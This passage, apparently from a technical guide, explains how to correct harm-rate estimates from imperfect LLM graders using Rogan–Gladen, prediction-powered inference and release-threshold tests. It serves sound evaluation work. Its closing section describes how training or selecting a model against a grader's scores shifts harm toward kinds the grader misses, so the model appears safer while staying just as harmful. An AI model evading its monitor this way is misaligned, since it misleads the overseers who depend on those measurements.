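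Too few labels can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. Its film data included only three labelled examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The labelling form also showed labellers the grader's verdict, which the paper acknowledges could have biased their labels towards it.

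Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. People label a random sample of the model's transcripts, and the grader scores both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

θ = h + λ(p − pₛ)

where h is the rate that people find in the sample, pₛ is the rate that the grader finds in the same sample, and p is the rate that the grader finds in the larger set. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

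For example, suppose people find 1.2% of 2,000 sampled transcripts harmful, and the grader flags 6.5% of the sample but 5.85% of the larger set. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly higher share of harmful transcripts than the larger set, so the method lowers the 1.2% estimate. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.55%. The best λ for this grader is about 0.15, which gives 1.1%.

The table shows how many randomly chosen transcripts people would have to label to get a 95% interval of the stated width, if the grader could score an unlimited number of more transcripts. The grader again has T = 90% and F = 5%.

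| Method | True rate 1%, within 0.5 points | True rate 50%, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1,500 | 380 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10,200 | 150 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7,400 | 110 |
| PPI++ | 1,300 | 110 |

The grader cuts labelling by more than half for the common behavior but barely reduces it for the rare one, even with PPI++. For the rare behavior, the other two corrections need far more labels than estimating the rate by hand. When harm is rare, most of this grader's flags are false alarms, so a small error in F has a large effect on the estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer labels than estimating by hand only if F fell below about 0.7%.

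*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for seven graders on Chatbot Arena data. None was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, which is easier for graders.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled set is not a random sample. Safety researchers may collect many harmful transcripts to measure T, for example. If half the labelled transcripts are harmful, the grader above flags 47.5% of them, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 wrongly adds 2.5 points to the apparent rate and estimates 8.35% when the true rate is 1%. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays correct here as long as T and F are the same in both sets.

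Measuring T and F on one model and reusing them for others can make a comparison less accurate. If model 2 has fewer false flags than model 1 and a tester applies model 1's error rates to it, the corrected rate is (0.0474 − 0.05)/0.85, or about −0.3%. This widens the gap in the wrong direction, from 1.1 points to 1.3.

Fiedler found the same effect on the biology questions. The table shows each estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The true lead was 4.8.

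| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Only PPI++ put Gemma clearly ahead, but it greatly overstated the lead with both graders, and one of its intervals missed the true value. The graders were too poor at judging Gemma's answers. T − F (Youden's J) was 0.09 for one grader and 0.18 for the other, on a scale where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect.

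Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a rate is corrected, how many labels the correction used and which models those labels came from. Reports should also give the grader's error rates and J for each model, with intervals. A large difference in J between two models is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J was not statistically clear, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind. When J is low or varies between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the best result.

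### Deciding whether a model crosses a release threshold

A release threshold might require that fewer than 2% of transcripts be harmful. A ranking can't show whether a model meets this limit, since even the safest model may exceed it. The raw rate from a grader can also give the wrong result. With the grader above, a model that never misbehaves has an apparent rate of 5% and fails. If a grader catches only 30% of harmful transcripts and never flags a harmless one, a model with a true rate of 5% has an apparent rate of 1.5% and passes.

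Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that allows for the grader's errors. It converts the limit on the true rate, α, into a limit on the apparent rate:

α′ = F + (T − F) × α

A limit of 2% becomes 6.7%. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error. For at most a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, the margin is

1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m₀]

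where n is the number of transcripts that only the grader scores, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless transcripts. The model passes if its apparent rate is below α′ minus the margin.

With 100,000 graded transcripts, 100 labelled harmful ones and 1,000 labelled harmless ones, the margin is 1.1 points, and the apparent rate must be below about 5.6%. A model with a true rate of 1% has an average apparent rate of 5.85%, so it passes only about a third of the time, even though it is well within the limit. With 10,000 labelled harmless transcripts, the margin falls to 0.4 points and the same model passes about 97% of the time. Feng and colleagues also prove that the grader must be accurate enough for their test to detect safe models more often than a test using the human labels alone.

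The result also depends on the scenarios. When Bloom was used to test models for bias towards themselves, giving the tool a single example transcript raised the measured rates. The *Petri 2.0* release describes the share of its scenarios that could elicit a given behavior as largely arbitrary. A 2% limit therefore means little unless the developer fixes the set of scenarios and can explain how those scenarios relate to real use.

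### After selection or training against the grader

Both corrections assume that the grader's errors on new transcripts resemble its errors on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues assume that T and F stay the same, and note that a grader's verdicts may also depend on features such as length and style. There is reason to expect T and F to change once developers use the grader's scores to select or train a model, because doing so favours transcripts that the grader wrongly approves.

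Filtering is the simplest case. If a developer discards the 585 flagged transcripts and trains the model on the other 9,415, the ten harmful transcripts that remain are all ones the grader missed, so its catch rate falls from 90% on the original harmful transcripts to zero on those left in the training data.

Training can shift a model's behavior in the same way. Suppose the grader flags all obvious harm, no subtle harm, and 5% of harmless transcripts, and a developer rewards the model for avoiding flags.

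| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious harm | 0.9% | 0% |
| Subtle harm | 0.1% | 1% |
| True rate of harm | 1% | 1% |
| Apparent rate | 5.85% | 4.95% |
| Corrected with the original error rates | 1% | −0.06% |

The model is as harmful as before, but the corrected rate is about zero. If subtle harm rose to 2%, the apparent rate would fall slightly further, to 4.9%, and the grader would rank the more harmful version as safer.

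Choosing among finished models can cause a milder form of this problem. A developer who tests 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags favors versions whose harm the grader tends to miss. This effect grows with the number of versions tested, and running the chosen version on fresh scenarios doesn't correct for it.

A retest after selection or training therefore has to include human labels for transcripts the grader didn't flag. Models instructed to misbehave, like those in the Bloom study, can supply more harmful examples, but only of the kinds the researchers thought to request. In the training example, a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts would have a 27% chance of containing at least one harmful transcript before training and a 96% chance afterwards.
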